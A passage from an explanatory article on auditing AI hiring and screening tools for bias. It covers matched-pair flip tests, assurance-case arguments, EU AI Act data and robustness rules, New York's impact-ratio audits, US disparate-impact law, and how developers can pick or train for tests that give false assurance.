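| The tool does not penalise career breaks or other proxies for sex without good reason | Matched pairs that differ in the proxy, and data on job performance | The size of each penalty, but not whether it is justified |
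| The score measures ability to do the job, equally well for both sexes | Scores compared with later performance | Nothing |
| Women and men pass at similar rates, or the employer can justify the gap | An outcome test on real applicants | Help in finding the cause of a gap |
| Recruiters treat the recommendations alike for both sexes | Records of final decisions | Nothing |
| The tool still behaves as it did in the test | Version records and repeated tests | Support, if the tester repeats it after each change |

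*Fair by design* (2024) applies the same approach to a clinical tool. One sub-claim is that the tool does not discriminate against marginalised patient groups.

Even the claim in the first row needs more than a low flip rate to support it. Burr and Leslie use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term "warrant" for the assumption that connects evidence to a claim. For example, a knock at the door is good evidence that your friend has arrived only if you were expecting her then. For the screening tool, the warrant is that the edits changed only the signs of the applicant's sex, that real applications contain similar signs, and that the tester used the employer's actual prompt. The test must also be able to detect a gap large enough to matter.

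Suppose a tester runs 2,000 independent pairs and 60 decisions flip, 31 against the woman and 29 against the man. The net shift is 0.1 percentage points against women. The standard error is about √60 / 2,000, or 0.39 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.7 points in women's favour to 0.9 points against them. If the employer had decided beforehand to accept a gap of up to 1.5 points, the result supports the claim that changing these names and pronouns shifts the average chance of an interview by less than 1.5 points, but not the broader claim that the tool is free of sex bias.

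### A swap that changed nothing

In *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, Turing Institute researchers Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025) tried this kind of argument on FinBERT, a small language model that labels financial news as positive, negative or neutral. They examined whether it treated news from richer and poorer parts of the world fairly.

One text in Sabuncuoglu and colleagues' data reported that new car registrations had fallen by 97%, in line with falls across Europe. FinBERT labelled this as positive, with 100% confidence. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" made no difference, so the researchers classed the mistake as a reliability problem rather than a fairness problem. Deleting a sentence about 1.68 million expected registrations turned the label negative, which suggests that the large number had caused the error.

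Their reading of this text is reasonable, but one text can't support a general claim. They also found that FinBERT labelled only 57% of a set of Indian news items correctly, compared with a reported performance of 0.88 on its original data. The two datasets may differ in difficulty, but a model that handles Indian news much worse than other news could be unfair in the way they were looking for, and swapping the names of continents would not reveal that.

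Burr and Leslie treat an assurance case as a living document that others can challenge. If another tester finds that adding a company description to the prompt creates a gap between demographic groups, as Karvonen and Marks did in their hiring experiments, the employer has to narrow its claim or fix the tool.

### European rules on data and robustness

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. The European Commission's *Article 10*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test these systems. Developers must examine the data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

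Article 10 doesn't name any test. A matched-pair test measures a model's outputs, so it can't show that the developer examined the data. It could help show that a remedy worked, for instance if flips against women became rarer after the developer rebalanced the training files. Article 10 also covers assumptions about what the data measure, which makes it relevant to mistakes like the health program's use of costs to stand for needs.

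Outcome tests often require data on people's ethnicity or health, whose use European data protection law restricts. Article 4a of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, added in 2026, lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. Matched applications with invented names are synthetic data, so a developer who wants to use real people's ethnicity should explain why invented applicants are not enough. One good reason is that swapping names leaves proxies in place. Sex is not on the list of specially protected data, so a simple comparison of women and men does not need this permission.

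Developers must delete the protected data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deletion protects privacy but may make it harder to repeat the same comparison on a later version. The permission also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and developers and users of other AI systems, but it does not oblige them to look for bias.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, in the text published before the July amendments, covers robustness. It requires high-risk systems to perform consistently and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Tests with typing errors and harmless rewordings fit this requirement well. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that robustness also concerns changes in the data a system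 receives, such as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. Article 15 sets no maximum flip rate, but it tells the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it may never have to meet Articles 10 and 15 for that tool. Ordinary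 European discrimination law still applies to the employers who use it.

### New York's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to divide the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. In the rule's own example, the tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, which gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.979. The auditor must also report results for combinations of sex and race.

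This is a group outcome test, and it can give the opposite result to a matched-pair test. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job. The tool rejects anyone with a career break, which excludes 40 women and 10 men, and selects half of the others. That leaves 30 women and 45 men selected, an impact ratio of 0.67. A matched-pair test would find no disparity, because changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision.

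A tool can also pass the impact-ratio test and fail the sensitivity test. If the employer raises women's scores until the tool selects 45 of them, the impact ratio becomes 1, but some decisions now depend on the applicant's sex.

Auditors must normally use records from real applicants. If there are too few for a statistically significant audit, the rule permits "test data", and the published summary must explain where the data came from. An auditor who used matched pairs would give women and men identical careers, including the same number of career breaks. The tool in the example would then get a perfect impact ratio of 1. Auditors can use invented applicants to estimate the tool's impact ratio for real applicants only if the invented careers differ between groups as the real ones do.

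For tools that give scores, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a gap among higher scores. Suppose scores follow a bell curve around 50 for both sexes, with a standard deviation of 10 for men and 8 for women. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 70, about 2.3% of men and 0.6% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.27.

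The law also sets no pass mark. American regulators have long used the "four-fifths rule", which generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. They collected 116 audits under the New York law and found that missing information about applicants' sex and race could often change the result under the four-fifths rule.

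The city's worked example shows how easily this can happen. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White ones, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. The example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

Employers decide whether the law covers their tool, and the definition makes it easy to conclude that it does not. The law covers a score that the employer uses alone, weights more than any other criterion or uses to overrule other conclusions. A score weighted at 30%, alongside two other criteria at 35% each, could fall outside it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Cunningham and Witt (2026), two employment lawyers, report that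 an audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found significant gaps in enforcement.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that excludes one group more than another, unless the employer can show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

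A matched-pair test is most useful in a case about disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described a test of causation under Title VII that changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. If women's applications consistently do worse than otherwise identical ones from men, that is good evidence that the tool's recommendation depends on sex. It doesn't show that anyone intended this, and intent may be hard to establish when a model has learned a pattern nobody programmed.

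A case about impact starts with outcome data, and the claimant generally has to identify the practice that causes the gap. Matched pairs can help identify it. In the example above, deleting the career break from the 40 women's files would let about 20 of them through, which points to the career-break rule as the cause. The employer could still try to show that career breaks predict poor performance in the job, and a matched-pair test provides no evidence about that.

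An employer who finds a gap in outcomes cannot raise women's scores to close it, because Title VII forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests on the basis of sex or race. Dropping the career-break rule for everyone would be a safer remedy, and it would leave the flip rate on sex at zero.

The federal government has recently retreated from disparate impact. In an executive order of April 2025, the president told agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then moved to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under Title VII. States can also add their own rules. Cunningham and Witt report that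 Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI.

These changes could tempt employers to run only flip tests on sex and race, since those tests match the kind of case federal agencies still pursue. But the tool that rejects people with career breaks would pass those tests.

### What official guidance recommends

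Official guidance is mostly about how to organise an evaluation. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, tells organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but leaves the choice of test to them. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Fairness* tells government bodies to define fairness for their purpose, choose matching metrics, set measurable acceptance criteria and plan what to do if the system later fails them. It also recommends consulting affected communities and having experts review the outputs, but doesn't mention changing inputs.

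British guidance focuses more on the argument. The data protection regulator, the ICO, covers assurance cases in its *Annexe 5* and refers readers to international standards for writing them. A government case study, *Alan Turing Institute and University of York*, describes the platform the two organisations built for writing assurance cases.

The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue entry on sensitivity analysis is much more specific about the technique, though it is not a legal standard. It warns that the conclusion can depend significantly on testers' subjective choices about how far to change an input and what to compare it with. For example, raising applicants' ages from 30 to 35 may not change any decisions, while raising them from 30 to 60 might change many.

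### How a good test can still give false assurance

A developer who chooses the test can choose one that the system passes. Gerchick and colleagues cite a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models that give the best-looking results. This is easy with language models, because the cue and the question format affect the result. Suppose a biased tool has an 80% chance of failing each of five independent tests. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. If the developer publishes only a test that the tool passed, the result is accurate but misleading. The simplest protection is to register the attributes, cues and thresholds before testing, and then publish every result.

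Developers can also train a model to pass the test, as Cyberey and colleagues warn. If a vendor trained a résumé screener on pairs that used well-known names from published audits, the model might learn to treat Emily and Lakisha alike but still change its output in response to names it had not seen in training. An auditor should therefore keep some names and cases secret. Replacing them regularly also helps, because a vendor that sees the test inputs can add them to its training data.

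A system can change after the test. New York's audits remain valid for a year, but a company can rewrite a prompt at any time, and a supplier can replace a model without changing the product's name. Burr and Leslie recommend monitoring a system in use against thresholds that the team sets early in the project. For a hiring tool, that could mean running a small set of matched pairs every week and the full test after any change to the model, the prompt or the cut-off score.

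An organization can also make a system consistent by treating the favored group worse. If a benefits office finds that its software approves 80% of men and 70% of otherwise identical women, it could close the gap by approving only 70% of men. The flip rate might fall to zero, but women would gain nothing and some men would lose benefits they were entitled to. An assurance case should therefore also report accuracy and include dependence tests, which check that relevant facts still affect the decision.

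### Auditing the purpose and assumptions

Andrea Saltelli, the statistician who criticised one-at-a-time testing, has also argued for sensitivity auditing. Cyberey and colleagues explain that this extends sensitivity analysis to the whole process of building a model, including how its makers framed the problem and what they assumed. In a 2013 checklist, Saltelli and colleagues tell auditors to look for hidden assumptions and to check that the modellers did the right calculations and did them correctly.

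In one illustration in New York's rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and women's impact ratio is 0.82. The auditor has to calculate that ratio but doesn't have to find out what "culture fit" means, which is where a sensitivity audit would start. If the developer trained the tool on managers' opinions of existing staff, the tool may reward applicants who resemble the managers. Changing the name on an application would not test for this, and an impact ratio of 1 would not rule it out.

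Burr and Leslie raise similar questions about a model that predicts which children are at risk. Its developers might train it to predict whether social services will take a child into care within six months of a visit. They can count these cases, but the outcome also reflects social workers' decisions and the availability of care. Burr and Leslie also want teams to consider, before they begin, whether an AI model is the right approach.

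Cyberey and colleagues adapt the idea into a six-step audit. The auditor identifies how people will use the model, states which concepts should or should not affect its output, and builds suitable test cases. The auditor then extracts the steering vectors, runs the test and checks the result against a threshold. The audit makes the requirement explicit before testing begins, but it is narrower than what Saltelli proposed. In their credit example, it checks whether gender affects the model's predictions, but not whether the bank should use a language model to assess borrowers.

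### What a test report should state

Sabuncuoglu and colleagues offer a template for recording fairness experiments. It has fields for the data sample, the sensitive characteristics, the model's name and, for each group, the value and threshold of every metric. It suits comparisons between groups, but a matched-pair test needs more detail. This invented report on the screening tool shows what to include:

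| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2, tested 4–6 November 2026; full prompt and settings attached |
| Use | Recommends candidates for interview; recruiters make the final choice |
| Requirement | Net shift reliably below 1.5 points; set on 1 October, before testing |
| Cases | 2,000 past applications for warehouse manager, one pair each |
| Edits | Names, titles and pronouns; all 40 names attached |
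| Comparison | Repeating the prompt changed 2.6% of decisions; paraphrasing changed 2.9% |
| Result | 31 flips against women, 29 against men; net shift 0.1 points against women (95% interval −0.7 to +0.9) |
| Smallest gap the test would probably detect | 1.1 points |
| Answers without a decision | 8 for women, 6 for men |
| Dependence check | Removing a required licence lowered the score in 97% of files |
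| Other tests run | With a longer company description, a gap of 2 points against men; results attached |
| Not tested | Age, disability, race combined with sex, career breaks |
| Tester | Outside auditor, paid by the vendor; the vendor did not see the names in advance |
| Valid until | Any change to the model, prompt or cut-off |

A vendor would most like to omit the entry under "Other tests run" because it shows that the tool can fail the requirement under a different prompt. An employer who plans to use a longer description should therefore not rely on the main result.

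Old reports also need to stay available. Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers and auditors had posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. If each report has its own permanent address, an applicant the tool rejected in March can find the test of the version running then.
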